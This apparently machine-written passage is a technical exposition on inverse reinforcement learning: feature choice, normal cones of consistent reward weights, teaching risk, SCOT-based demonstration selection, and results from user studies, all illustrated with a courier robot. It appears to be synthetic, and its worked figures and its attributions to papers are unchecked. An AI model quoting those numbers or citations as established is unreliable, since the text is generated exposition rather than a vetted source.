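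Choosing units that make the cone narrow doesn't necessarily improve the guarantee on loss either. The bound from the previous section is the distance between two weight vectors of length 1 times the diameter of the polytope. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0), which have length 1 in any of these units, and the observer plans with any weights in C's cone. In kilometres, those weights can be up to 45° from the true ones and the polytope's diameter is 4.47, so the bound on the loss is 3.4. In units of 100 metres, they are at most 5.7° away, but the diameter is 40.05, so the bound is 4.0.

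### Leaving a feature out

The consistent rewards that a set of features can express are the intersection of the cone of all consistent rewards with the subspace of expressible rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for any convex class of rewards, assuming that the expert is optimal under some reward in the class. For linear rewards without a bonus for randomness, this assumption always holds, because the class includes the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. If a class excludes zero and contains no consistent reward, their method returns the rewards under which the expert is least suboptimal.

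Adding features can only enlarge the subspace of rewards they can express, so it never removes a consistent reward. If w is consistent, appending a zero weight for the new feature gives the same reward function, so the extended vector is also consistent. Removing a feature keeps only the members of the cone whose weight on that feature is zero.

Leaving out a feature projects the polytope along that feature's axis. According to a lemma in *Neighborly cubical polytopes*, a face of a polytope projects to a face of the image if one of its normal vectors is orthogonal to the direction of projection. *Polyhedral surfaces of high genus* describes the faces of a projection in the same way. In the courier example, these normal vectors are the weight vectors that give the missing feature zero weight.

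Without the park feature, the five routes lie on a line at 0, 3, 4, 2 and 2 parcels. C has the most parcels, so the consistent weights are the ray w₁ ≥ 0. Without the parcel feature, the routes lie at 0, 0, 2, 4 and 2 stretches of park. C is strictly between B and D, so a positive weight on park makes D optimal, a negative weight makes A and B optimal, and C is optimal only when the weight is zero.

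The observer needs to include parcels as a feature even when the question is only about the park. The full cone contains weights with w₂ = 1 and weights with w₂ = −1, so its projection onto the park axis is the whole axis. Its intersection with that axis is a single point. The projection gives the possible park weights when parcels may also matter, while the intersection gives those possible for a robot that doesn't care about parcels.

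The angular share does not reliably measure these changes, because it can fall or rise when an added feature enlarges the set of consistent rewards. Without the park feature, the weights lie on a line, which has only two directions. One of them is consistent, so the share is 50%, and adding the park feature lowers it to 19.9%. If the observer instead starts with only the park feature, the share is 0, and adding the parcels feature raises it to 19.9%.

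### When only the zero reward remains

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, propose a test for this kind of collapse. For each time step, they collect the features of all the actions the expert takes and those of all the actions it rejects, then check whether a plane separates the two sets. If no time step has such a plane, they conclude that zero is the only consistent reward.

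The test works for a single decision. C's park count of 2 lies between the counts of the routes it beat, so no threshold on park count separates C from the rest.

With several states, the test can fail. Suppose the robot starts at one of two depots. The first offers routes with 4 or 3 parcels, the second offers routes with 2 or 1, and the robot always takes the larger load. No threshold separates the loads it takes (4 and 2) from the loads it rejects (3 and 1), but a positive weight on parcels explains both choices. The observer has to compare actions within each state, as in Ng and Russell's condition. At each depot, the chosen load exceeds the rejected one by 1.

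Lazzati and colleagues state their result mainly for linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. The probabilities of all next states add up to 1, so the features in a linear MDP can always express a constant reward. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so in a linear MDP the zero reward is never the only one consistent with the demonstrated policy.

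### Features that add nothing

Some new features widen the cone without giving the observer any information about behaviour. These include features that no policy can change, such as the trip count from earlier or the hours of rain during the robot's shift.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a state variable exogenous if its next value depends on its current value but not on the agent's actions or the other variables. Its examples include weather, customer demand and stock prices. If the state includes an exogenous variable, an unrestricted reward cannot be determined from demonstrations, even up to a constant, no matter how many experts in different environments provide them. This is because a reward that depends only on an exogenous variable, such as the weather, adds the same amount to every policy's return.

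The observer can drop the rain feature without affecting any prediction of behaviour. But a feature that counts stretches of park driven in the rain can affect predictions, because route C has some of these stretches and route B has none. An observer who removes every feature that involves rain can no longer describe a robot that penalises park driving only in the rain.

A feature can also be a duplicate. Suppose the observer records the park twice, once from the map and once from the odometer, and gives each record its own weight. Only the sum of the two weights affects the reward, so adding any amount to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the reward unchanged. The set of consistent reward functions is the same as before, but C's angular share drops from 19.9% to 15.2%. Two copies have the same effect on the share as multiplying the feature by √2. A hundred copies are equivalent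 to multiplying it by ten and reduce the share to 2.4%.

In both cases the polytope is flat. With the rain feature it lies at a constant height, and with the duplicate it lies in the tilted plane where the two counts agree. *A Note on Touching Cones and Faces* (2010) gives a formula that covers both. If lin(M) is the space of directions along which the polytope M extends, the normal cone at a point μ is

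N(μ) = (N(μ) ∩ lin(M)) + lin(M)^⊥,

where lin(M)^⊥ contains every vector perpendicular to those directions. The first term holds whatever the observer has learned. The second is the lineality space.

Designers who write rewards by hand also try to remove redundant terms. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, draw a graph of which measurable outcomes cause which others, then choose the minimum-cost set that covers all the outcomes of interest. An outcome is covered if it is in the set or all its direct causes are covered. This method can remove outcomes that aren't redundant in a linear reward. Suppose customers tip the robot only when it brings a fourth parcel. The parcel count causes the tip, so including the count also covers the tip, but no linear function of parcels and park equals the tip on all five routes. A designer who drops the tip can't reward the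 fourth parcel without also rewarding the first three.

### A feature on which the routes differ

Now add the level crossings from the previous section, with one crossing on D, one on E and none on the other routes. The comparisons between C and the rest become:

| C compared with | Inequality |
|---|---|
| A | 4w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0 |
| B | w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0 |
| D | 2w₁ − 2w₂ − w₃ ≥ 0 |
| E | 2w₁ − w₃ ≥ 0 |

None of these follows from the others, so the cone is a pyramid with four sides. Its slice at w₃ = 0 is the old cone, but it also contains (−1, 3, −9). These weights penalize delivering parcels, reward the park and heavily penalize level crossings. Under them, the robot gets 2 from C, 1 from D, and 0 or less from the other routes. With two features, the observer could conclude that the robot valued parcels, but only by assuming that level crossings don't matter.

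C's angular share hardly registers the difference:

| Features | Corners of the polytope | Mean share | Share at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Park | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| Parcels and park | 4 | 25% | 19.9% |
| Parcels, park and crossings | 5 | 20% | 19.8% |

Adding features never reduces the number of corners, because every corner of the original polytope is the projection of at least one corner of the new one. The mean share therefore never rises, even though the set of rewards consistent with each policy never shrinks.

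The fifth corner is E. With two features, E was inside the polygon, and only the zero reward made it optimal. With level crossings as a third feature, E is the only optimum under the weights (0, −1, 3), which reward crossings and penalize the park.

### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues study a teacher whose reward depends on features that the learner sees only in part. The learner sees Aφ(s), as in the rewriting above, but A no longer has to be invertible. For example, A might select some features and drop the rest. The kernel of A, the set of vectors v with Av = 0, contains the differences in feature totals that the learner can't see.

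They define the teaching risk for true weights w\* of length 1 as

ρ = max { w\*·v : Av = 0 and |v| ≤ 1 }.

The teaching risk is the length of the part of w\* that lies in the kernel. If the true weights are proportional to (3, 1), the teaching risk is 0.32 for a learner that sees only parcels and 0.95 for one that sees only the park.

If the learner's policy matches the teacher's in every feature the learner sees, their true returns differ by at most ρ times the distance between their full feature expectations. Haug and colleagues show how large this difference can be with a corridor of five cells, whose rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before scaling w\* to length 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at each step, and the learner sees only whether it is in the middle cell. Under the best policy, the agent heads right and then alternates between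 the last two cells. Under the mirror image of this policy, the agent heads left and passes through the middle cell equally often, so the learner can't tell the two policies apart, but the return is the negative of the best policy's. The teacher can improve the worst case by demonstrating a policy that goes to the middle cell and alternates between it and the cell to its right, because the mirror image of that policy has a less negative return.

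In Proposition 1, they make the stronger claim that if the teaching risk is above zero, a policy that is optimal under w\* is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. They should have excluded the zero reward. The corridor is consistent with the claim, because the best policy visits the middle cell more often than some policies and less often than others, so no non-zero weight on that cell makes that policy optimal.

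The courier example does not fit this. A learner who sees only parcels has a teaching risk of 0.32 when the true weights are proportional to (3, 1), and 0.71 when they are proportional to (1, 1). Yet C is optimal under both weightings, and also under a reward for parcels alone.

The discrepancy comes from the assumption, which Haug and colleagues describe as technical, that the set of feature expectations has a smooth boundary. A smooth boundary has only one outward normal direction at each point, so the normal cone at the optimal policy is a single ray through w\*. The learner can express only rewards whose weights lie in the subspace perpendicular to the kernel of A. This subspace contains the ray if w\* has no component in the kernel, that is, if ρ = 0. Otherwise the ray meets the subspace only at the origin.

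But Haug and colleagues assume a finite set of states, so their model gives a polytope. A lemma in *Centro-affine spectral geometry of polytopes* (2026) shows that the normal cone at each corner of a polytope is full-dimensional. A slice through such a cone can contain other weights without containing w\*.

The proposition still describes polytopes with many narrow cones fairly well. For example, a regular polygon with 360 corners has a cone 1° wide at each corner. If the learner loses one of the two features, the polygon becomes a line segment, and almost every corner lands between its ends. The policies at those corners are then optimal only under the zero reward.

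Their Theorem 2 doesn't need a smooth boundary. It promises the learner some weights of length 1 under which the truly optimal policy falls short of the best by no more than

diameter · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where the diameter is that of the feature-expectation polytope and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. For the courier with true weights (3, 1), the bound is 1.5 if the learner sees only parcels, and the actual shortfall is 0. If the learner sees only the park, the bound is 13.4. Park counts range only from 0 to 4, so this rules nothing out.

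Haug and colleagues ran experiments on 20-by-20 grids with 100 features, giving learners random matrices A. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, and Haug and colleagues call their bound on the loss in true return overly conservative.

They then let the teacher add features one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the teaching risk most. On a smaller grid, the teacher usually started with a cell that had a large reward or a large penalty. This method did much better than adding features at random and nearly as well as simulating the learner with every candidate feature, which took far longer.

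Calculating the teaching risk requires knowing w\*, so a teacher can do it but an observer trying to infer w\* can't. The risk also depends on the units of measurement. For the learner who sees only parcels, it falls from 0.32 to 0.03 if the teacher measures the park in units of 100 metres.

### Few features or many

A short list of features makes the weights easier to determine. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a 400-state model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. Observing the firm under two levels of volatility doesn't determine an unrestricted reward, but it does determine a reward known to be a combination of certain features. The firm is modeled as receiving a bonus for randomness, so its action frequencies give equations that the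 reward must satisfy. For such agents, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's check that the features can't express any shaping terms is enough to recover the reward exactly. An exactly optimal expert still leaves a cone of possible weights, but the cone has fewer dimensions when there are fewer features.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when rewards can change over time, any choice of value function yields a reward that explains the policy. Finding such a reward is therefore easy, but the observer needs prior knowledge to choose among them, and a list of features is one way to state that knowledge. Arora and Doshi note that designing features by hand adds to the engineering burden, and Shi and Knox assign each feature a cost for measuring it.

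An observer can choose badly if the true reward depends on a feature they left out. An observer who considers only parcels finds a single ray of weights, and so appears to know the reward up to scale. Suppose the true weights are (3, 1) and route C closes. This observer would send the robot along B, for a true return of 9, when D would return 10. An observer who had included the park would know that some weights in C's cone favour B and others favour D, and could ask before choosing a route.

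Demonstrations sometimes reveal that a feature is missing. If only zero or neutral weights remain in the cone, as when the observer leaves out parcels, either the list of features is too short or the demonstrations contain errors. But a feature can still be missing when other weights remain, as when the observer leaves out the park.

This test becomes less sensitive as the feature list grows. If the features can express every reward on state-action pairs, every deterministic policy is at a corner of the polytope and has a full-dimensional cone, so the test can't detect a problem from any deterministic behaviour. Arora and Doshi define a version of the problem in which the observer has an incomplete list and must find the missing features along with the reward. Adding features until the behaviour is optimal under some weights would be a poor way to solve it, since one extra feature was enough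 to rationalise route E.

An unnecessary feature visibly widens the cone, but a missing one can leave a narrow cone that excludes the true weights, with nothing in the data to reveal the error. An observer who has only the demonstrations and is unsure whether level crossings matter therefore does better to include them and rely on conclusions that hold throughout the larger cone. For the courier, w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0 still holds because neither B nor C has a crossing. The other constraint, w₁ ≥ w₂, came from comparing C with D, which does have a crossing, so it no longer follows unless the observer can rule out an aversion to crossings.

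## How demonstrations narrow the cone within one environment

With the features fixed, the cone depends on which alternatives the observer can rule out. Suppose the observer sees the courier take route C, but has an incomplete map and discovers the other four routes one at a time. Each discovery rules out an alternative and adds a half-space constraint:

| Routes ruled out | Span of the cone |
|---|---|
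| A | 180° |
| A and B | 143.1° |
| A, B and D | 71.6° |
| A, B, D and E | 71.6° |

Ruling out only B and D would also have left a cone of 71.6°, whereas ruling out A, B and E leaves one of 116.6°. Ruling out two well-placed alternatives can therefore narrow the cone more than ruling out three others.

This follows from the directions of the difference vectors, which are C's feature counts minus those of each other route. The vectors point at 26.6° for A, 63.4° for B, −45° for D and 0° for E. In the plane, the cone spans 180° minus the angle between the two outermost vectors, here the 108.4° between B's and D's. A's and E's vectors lie between those two, so they don't narrow the cone further.

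### Redundant constraints

A constraint is redundant if dropping it doesn't change the cone. By Farkas' lemma, this happens exactly when its vector is a non-negative combination of the other constraints' vectors. For instance, E's vector (2, 0) is two thirds of B's (1, 2) plus two thirds of D's (2, −2).

With more features, a linear program can check whether a constraint is redundant. To test the constraint w·v ≥ 0, the observer drops it and minimizes w·v under the remaining constraints, with each weight between −1 and 1. If the minimum is zero, the remaining constraints imply the tested one, so it is redundant. For route B the minimum is −1.5, at the weights (½, −1). Under these weights C returns 0, which is no worse than A, D or E, but B returns 1.5. Without B's constraint, the observer would wrongly accept these weights.

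Brown and Niekum first scale every vector to length 1 and delete duplicates and zeros. They then go through the list once, deleting each redundant constraint as soon as they find it. Testing every constraint before deleting any would be a mistake, because two constraints can each be redundant only while the other remains. This can happen when routes tie. In the version of the courier example with level crossings as a third feature, suppose the robot takes both B and C, so that w₁ = −2w₂. Comparing C with E gives 2w₁ − w₃ ≥ 0, and comparing B with E gives w₁ − 2w₂ − w₃ ≥ 0. The tie makes these constraints equivalent, so the observer can delete either one but not both.

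### Counting the cones

Each comparison corresponds to a line through the origin that separates the weights under which C beats the alternative from those under which it loses. The courier's four lines divide the plane into eight wedges. C beats the same routes under all the weights in a wedge, and its cone is the wedge where it beats all four. Four comparisons have 16 conceivable win-loss patterns, but only eight occur, one for each wedge.

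With k features, the lines become planes of dimension k − 1. If n of them pass through the origin in general position, the number of cones they cut is

cones(n, k) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} (n−1 choose i).

*Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) credits Steiner with the result in two and three dimensions and Schläfli with the general case. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the equivalent formula for the number of ways a plane through the origin can separate n points into two classes. General position means that any j of the planes, for j up to k, meet in a space of dimension k − j (Hug and Schneider, 2015, *Random conical tessellations*). In two dimensions this only requires that no two lines coincide. In three dimensions, no two planes may coincide and no three may share a line.

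Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, sketches a proof that adds the planes one at a time. The n existing planes cut a new one into cones(n, k−1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing cone in two. Therefore

cones(n+1, k) = cones(n, k) + cones(n, k−1),

and the formula follows because a single plane makes two cones.

The recursion also shows how quickly new comparisons become redundant. A new plane cuts a fraction cones(n, k−1)/cones(n, k) of the existing cones, and the new comparison is redundant for the rest. With eight features, the 17th plane cuts 61% of the cones, but the 101st cuts only 7%. Cover used this kind of ratio to calculate how often a set of classified examples leaves the class of a new example undecided.

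Most constraints are redundant, meaning that they don't form a side of the cone. Cover and Efron prove that if the planes are random and symmetrically distributed, the average number of sides of a cone approaches 2(k − 1) as the number of planes grows, where k is the number of features. A 9-by-9 grid with four actions has 243 comparisons, three for each cell, and each comparison gives one plane. With eight features, 243 planes in general position would cut the space of weights into about 18 trillion cones, but the average cone would have only about 14 sides.

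When there are few comparisons, finding some weights that fit them is weak evidence. If coin tosses decided which side of each plane counts as correct, the chance that some non-zero weights satisfied all n comparisons would be cones(n, k)/2ⁿ. Cover shows that this chance is exactly one half when n = 2k, as with the courier's four comparisons and two features. Adding the level crossings as a third feature raises it to 14/16.

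The comparisons in a real environment are rarely in general position. Brown and Niekum's six-cell grid gives fifteen inequalities, but twelve are multiples of w_white ≤ 0, because many rejected moves only keep the agent on white cells for longer. The other three involve the grey cell, so there are four distinct lines, which cut the plane into eight wedges instead of the 30 that fifteen distinct lines would make. If an environment never ends and its features can express a constant reward, all the planes also contain the line of constant rewards, so the formula applies with k − 1 in place of k. The difference vectors aren't independent draws, since they all come from the same policy and transitions. The formula is an upper limit on the number of cones, and the average of 2(k − 1) sides is only a rough guide.

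### Where the demonstration starts

A courier with a single decision reveals its whole policy in one trip, but in most environments a demonstration shows the agent's choices only in the states it passes through. Brown and Niekum state, as a corollary of Ng and Russell's theorem, that such a demonstration gives the constraint w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every alternative action b, but only at the state-action pairs (s, a) it contains.

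In the six-cell grid, the start state determines how many of these constraints the observer gets. The grey cell is in the middle of the top row, next to the terminal cell.

| Start of the demonstration | Constraints left after removing redundant ones | Span |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | w_white ≤ 0, w_grey ≤ 2.539 w_white | 21.5° |
| Bottom right or bottom middle | w_white ≤ 0, w_grey ≤ w_white | 45° |
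| Grey cell | w_white ≤ 0, w_grey ≤ 0.1 w_white | 84.3° |
| Bottom left | w_white ≤ 0 | 180° |

A demonstration that starts in the top right reveals the entire cone, because the agent takes a longer route to avoid the grey cell only from there. A demonstration from the bottom middle shows that grey is no better than white, but not that it is worse, because going around the grey cell takes no longer than going through it. Brown and Niekum compare demonstrations like these to show that some parts of an optimal policy are more informative than others.

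### When the observer doesn't know what comes next

The corollary uses the demonstrator's policy after every action, including in states the demonstration never reaches. A teacher who knows the policy can do this calculation, but an observer who has seen only the demonstration can't. The weights that fit the demonstration may also differ from the set the corollary gives.

Suppose a robot can stay at the depot, for a return of 0, or drive to a junction, where it either delivers one parcel or drives one stretch of park. The observer sees it set off and nothing more. Driving to the junction is optimal if the better of the two options there is worth at least zero, that is, if

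max(w₁, w₂) ≥ 0.

The weights (1, −5) fit because the robot would deliver the parcel, and (−5, 1) fit because it would drive through the park. Their midpoint (−2, −2) doesn't fit, because both options would be worse than staying at the depot. The consistent weights fill three quarters of the plane, so they don't form a convex cone.

If the robot went on to deliver the parcel unobserved, the corollary would give the half-plane w₁ ≥ 0. This excludes (−5, 1), although those weights are consistent with everything the observer saw. An observer who also saw the delivery would have reason to exclude them.

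The corollary can also admit weights under which the demonstration is not optimal. For the start in the bottom left of the grid, it only compares ending the episode at once with moving right and then following the demonstrator's policy, which leads straight back to the start. It therefore accepts weights of −1 on white and 5 on grey, although under these weights the agent would do far better by walking to the grey cell and bumping into the wall there forever. Comparing the demonstrated path with every possible alternative adds the constraint w_grey ≤ 0 and halves the cone's span to 90°. For the other starts in the table, this fuller comparison gives the same cones as the corollary.

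In general, let p be the feature totals of one possible continuation after the demonstrated action a, and let q be those of one possible continuation after an alternative. The demonstrated action is optimal if some p satisfies w·p ≥ w·q for every q. For each p, the weight vectors w that satisfy these inequalities form a convex cone, and the consistent set is the union of these cones. A linear program can search any one cone, but the number of possible continuations can grow exponentially with the number of unseen states. Because the union may not be convex, averaging several consistent weight vectors may give a vector outside the set, as with (−2, −2).

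The union reduces to a single cone when only one continuation is possible, as when the observer sees a complete trajectory in an environment without randomness. If transitions are random, even a complete trajectory shows only one possible course of events, and the observer doesn't see what the agent would have done in the others.

### Choosing demonstrations that cover the constraints

A teacher who knows the policy can start from the full cone and look for a small set of demonstrations that reveals it. Brown and Niekum recognised this as a set cover problem, where the goal is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every item in a list. Here the items are the non-redundant constraints, and each demonstration is the set of constraints it gives.

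Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

1. It finds the optimal policy for the teacher's reward and computes the vectors μ(s, a).
2. It lists the constraints of the full cone and removes the redundant ones by linear programming.
3. It generates candidate demonstrations from every possible start and records which of the remaining constraints each one gives.
4. It repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most constraints not yet covered, and stops when none are left.

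In the six-cell grid, a single demonstration from the top right covers both constraints. The algorithm solves only one planning problem, in the first step. It also doesn't need to estimate volume, so it avoids a problem in Cakmak and Lopes's method, where ties produced a false estimate of zero uncertainty.

### What the greedy method guarantees

Brown and Niekum claim that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, and they cite two papers on greedy algorithms as proof. This can't be right as written, because 1 − 1/e is about 0.63 and no method can reveal the cone with 63% of the minimum number of demonstrations.

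A short calculation shows what the greedy method does guarantee. Suppose q demonstrations are enough to cover all m constraints. At any stage, those q demonstrations together cover everything still missing, so at least one of them covers a share of 1/q or more. The greedy choice covers at least as many, and after t choices at most

m(1 − 1/q)^t

constraints remain. After q choices this is at most m/e, so the greedy method has covered at least 63% of the constraints. That is where 1 − 1/e comes from, and it answers the question of how much a teacher can cover with a fixed number of demonstrations. To cover everything, the teacher has to continue until the expression falls below 1, which takes at most q ln m choices, rounded up. The usual guarantee for greedy set cover is therefore logarithmic: SCOT may need up to about ln m times as many demonstrations as the best selection.

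Greedy selection can pick more demonstrations than necessary. Suppose there are six constraints and three demonstrations. The first covers constraints 1 to 3, the second covers 4 to 6, and the third covers 2, 3, 5 and 6. The first two together cover all six, but the greedy method starts with the third because it covers the most, and then needs both of the others to cover constraints 1 and 4.

Another gap in the theorem concerns the learner. Brown and Niekum prove it for learners such as Bayesian IRL, which assigns each candidate reward a probability based on how well it explains the demonstrations. These learners don't know the teacher's policy, so they work out the best continuation separately for each candidate. They therefore end up with the union of cones described above, whereas SCOT selects demonstrations using the corollary.

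Suppose a robot can drive to a junction and choose between a parcel and a stretch of park, or take an equally long road on which a coin toss decides for it. The teacher's robot drives to the junction and delivers the parcel. Under this policy, the junction is worth w₁ and the coin toss (w₁ + w₂)/2, so the corollary gives w₁ ≥ w₂. The decision at the junction gives the same constraint. If each demonstration is a single state-action pair, SCOT may therefore show only the turn towards the junction. But a robot that prefers the park would also turn towards the junction to make its own choice, so the learner still cannot tell which option the teacher's robot prefers. A demonstration of the whole trip would have shown the robot choosing the parcel.

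### The test on random grids

Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with Cakmak and Lopes's volume-based method on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, one of them active in each cell. They ran the volume-based method with different numbers of sampled weight vectors. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, and the learner planned with the reward that made the demonstrations most likely.

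| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Incorrect actions | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| SCOT with redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.0 |

SCOT was about ten thousand times faster than the best volume-based run and left almost no loss. The gap between the coin-toss example and the theorem evidently did little harm on these grids, even though single-pair demonstrations are the most vulnerable to it.

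Removing redundant constraints made a large difference to the number of demonstrations. Without that step, SCOT showed the learner what to do in most of the 81 cells, and the learner performed no better for it in any way that matters. (Brown and Niekum put the slight difference in incorrect actions down to randomness in the learner's search.)

The comparison with the volume-based method is weaker evidence of how well each method picks demonstrations, because the volume-based runs stopped much earlier. Random selection, with about as many pairs as SCOT, also did far better than the volume-based runs, with a loss of 0.015. The fairest test of SCOT's selection is against those random pairs, where SCOT cut the share of incorrect actions from 10.1% to 0.7% with slightly fewer pairs.

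The volume-based runs could hardly have succeeded with so few pairs. In this experiment a pair gives at most three constraints, one for each rejected action, so a sharper version of the logarithmic guarantee limits greedy selection to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, times the minimum number of pairs. SCOT selected 17.2 pairs on average, so even the best cover of the same constraints needs at least 9.4 on average, more than the 8.5 at which the longest volume-based run stopped.

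A learner can't run SCOT, because the algorithm needs the optimal policy from the start. Brown and Niekum used it as a benchmark for learners that choose the starting states of the demonstrations they request. They tested these learners on 100 random 10-by-10 grids with ten features, where each request produced an optimal 20-step trajectory. All the strategies did about equally well at first. With more requests, asking about the state where the learner was least sure of the action did no better than asking at random. A strategy that asked about states where the learner might be losing the most return came close to SCOT. SCOT doesn't give a strict lower bound on the number of requests, because it can select more demonstrations than necessary.

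### Learners who know that somebody chose the demonstration

A learner who knows that a teacher picked the demonstration can also learn from what the teacher left out. Brown and Niekum give the example of a row of states coloured orange, white and black. Several policies agree with a single short demonstration, and ordinary Bayesian IRL assigns equal probability to rewards that lead to any of them. But if the teacher had preferred black to both other colours, a more informative demonstration would have run the whole row from left to right. Their modified learner concludes that orange and black are equally good and both better than white.

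The modified learner multiplies the usual probability of the demonstrations by a factor that shrinks the more their informativeness differs from that of the demonstrations SCOT would select for the same reward. In a simulated task of placing a ball in one of four bins, the modified learner learned more efficiently from SCOT's demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL did. This extra narrowing is justified only if the teacher chooses demonstrations well. If a careless teacher happened to give the same short demonstration, the learner would draw the same conclusion about orange and black without good reason.

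### The alternatives a person has in mind

People watching a robot are unlikely to consider every other action at every state on its path. Lee and colleagues argue that observers compare the path with the one they expected. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. A person who expected it to go straight through can infer that the penalty for mud is at least that of two steps. That person may now expect the robot to detour even where avoiding the mud takes four extra steps. When the robot goes through the mud there, the surprised person can infer that the penalty is at most that of four steps.

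Ng and Russell's single deviations, by contrast, can include a path that avoids the mud at first and goes through it later. No reward in the example would produce such a path, so a person would be unlikely to think of it.

Lee and colleagues therefore sample weight vectors that the person might currently believe and find the best path under each. They compare the robot's path with these paths and choose the demonstration that most reduces the area of remaining weights on the unit sphere. Comparing whole paths can add constraints to those from a single demonstration, because the imagined path may visit states that the demonstration doesn't, but it adds none to those from single deviations when the observer knows the whole policy. In the six-cell grid, an observer who suspects that grey is rewarding expects an agent in the bottom left to walk to the grey cell. When the agent ends the episode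 instead, the observer learns that w_grey ≤ 0, which is the constraint that the corollary missed.

The researchers tested the method online with 216 participants and excluded four as outliers. Each participant saw five to seven demonstrations by a robot in each of three simulated settings, which had three features each, and then predicted the robot's best path in 18 new environments. Participants knew the features but not the weights. The researchers selected demonstrations using the paths a person might expect for half of the participants and using single deviations for the other half. Both selections left the same area of weights at the end, so by that measure they contained the same information.

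| Difficulty of the test | Correct, expected paths | Correct, single deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 83% | 90% |
| High | 44% | 37% |

Participants who saw demonstrations selected with expected paths did better on hard tests and worse on easy ones. The advantage on hard tests was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the difference across all tests wasn't significant. These participants also reported more mental effort. Introducing the features gradually through the demonstrations had no detectable effect.

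The study more clearly supported a measure of test difficulty. Lee and colleagues took the region of weights that a person probably still considers possible and calculated how much of it would lead to the correct prediction. A smaller overlap should make the test harder. Participants predicted the best path in 86% of tests with a large overlap, 71% with a medium one and 40% with a small one. They were also less confident when the overlap was small.

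Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, suggest that the earlier demonstrations moved on too quickly from the simple lessons. In their new model of a learner, weights on the wrong side of a constraint become less likely the further they are from it, rather than being ruled out, since a person may not have understood the demonstration. In an experiment with 206 participants, one group saw only demonstrations chosen in advance. The other took tests along the way and received corrections and further demonstrations until they got the answers right. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for both groups. In the final tests, the paths predicted by the group that received corrections fell short of the best return by 0.24 on average, against 0.42 for the other group, a reduction of 43%. Most of the difference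 came from the harder of the two settings, and participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot didn't differ significantly between the groups.

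## What other environments and other kinds of feedback add

Once the observer has accounted for every alternative to the demonstrated policy, the weights that remain form the normal cone, and more demonstrations of the same policy don't narrow it. The courier could take route C every day for a year, and the observer still wouldn't know whether it likes the park. To narrow the cone, the observer has to watch the robot choose from other options or learn more about the options it has already turned down.

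### A second depot

Suppose the robot also works from a second depot, where it has four routes and takes route H. The features and weights are the same as before.

| Route | Parcels | Stretches through the park | Inequality from comparing H with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 | 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 |
| G | 3 | 0 | w₂ ≥ 0 |
| H | 3 | 1 | |
| J | 1 | 2 | 2w₁ ≥ w₂ |

The cone at H runs from (1, 0) to (1, 2) and spans 63.4°. The true weights must lie both in this cone and in the cone at C, which runs from (2, −1) to (1, 1). The two overlap between (1, 0) and (1, 1), a span of 45°. The observer now knows that the robot doesn't dislike the park and values a stretch of it at no more than one parcel.

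The intersection is itself a normal cone. To see this, treat the two choices as one decision and add up the feature counts, so that C followed by H gives seven parcels and three stretches of park. The sums for all pairs of routes span a new polygon. A pair has the highest total return exactly when each route is the best at its own depot, so the normal cone at (7, 3) is the intersection of the cones at C and H. The new polygon has six corners:

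| Routes taken | Span of the cone |
|---|---|
| A and F | 116.6° |
| B and G | 63.4° |
| C and G | 26.6° |
| C and H | 45° |
| D and H | 18.4° |
| D and J | 90° |

The other 14 of the 20 possible pairs can occur only when routes tie. With six cones instead of four, the mean share falls from 25% to 16.7%.

The second depot helped because the boundary between the cones of G and H, the ray through (1, 0), runs through the middle of C's cone. A new environment adds no information if none of its boundaries pass through the current cone. If the second depot had offered the first depot's routes with one extra parcel on each, the polygon would have moved without changing shape, and the robot would have had to make the same choice again.

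Environments can duplicate each other in less obvious ways. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, considers rewards on state-action pairs and shows that two different sets of transition probabilities can produce the same optimal actions under every reward. Near any environment with n states and no zero probabilities, there is an n(n − 1)-dimensional family of such duplicates. The earlier formula for consistent rewards, v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − c(s, a), suggests how to build one. For action a, the first two terms are the entries of (I − γP_a)v. Suppose the new transition matrices P′_a satisfy

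I − γP′_a = (I − γP_a)M

for every action a, with the same invertible matrix M each time. Then using v in the new environment gives the same rewards as using Mv in the old one, so every policy keeps its set of consistent rewards. The rows of M must sum to 1 for the new probabilities to do so, which leaves n² − n free entries and agrees with Batra's count.

### Environments of the observer's choosing

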